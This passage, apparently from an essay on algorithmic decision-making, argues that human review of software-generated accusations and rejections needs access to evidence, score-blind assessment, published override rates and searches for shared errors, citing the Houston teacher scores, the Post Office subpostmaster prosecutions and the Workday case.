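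The argument for relying on human review is weaker when the software's output is itself the accusation. Texas law already gave Houston's teachers a hearing where they could present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, but this didn't help them check their scores. Subpostmasters had criminal trials, which are among the most elaborate forms of human review, but the courts trusted the computer too and so convicted them. People accused on the basis of a software output need access to the evidence behind it as well as a new reviewer.

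Reviewers may also defer to a score they have seen. A company can reduce this risk by having reviewers assess the file before seeing the score and by giving them the authority to overturn the result. It should publish how often reviews change decisions. If almost none do, either the system is very accurate or the reviews are a formality, and reviewing a sample of cases without the score would help tell which. People have biases too, as the experiments with names on résumés showed, so the company should compare reviewers' decisions between groups.

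Cost is a reasonable but not decisive objection to reviews. If 1 per cent of the 1.1 billion rejections in the Workday case had led to a ten-minute review, the reviews would have taken about 1.8 million hours, or roughly 1,000 working years. Thousands of employers could afford that over several years, but they could not afford a thorough review of every rejection.

Reviewing cases one at a time can also hide a fault they share. If a reviewer corrects one applicant's score because the software misread her employment dates, the software may have made the same mistake with hundreds of others who were refused and never appealed. The company should then search its records for those applicants and rerun their cases. For years, the Post Office treated each subpostmaster's shortfall as a separate case of dishonesty or carelessness while evidence of a shared cause accumulated.
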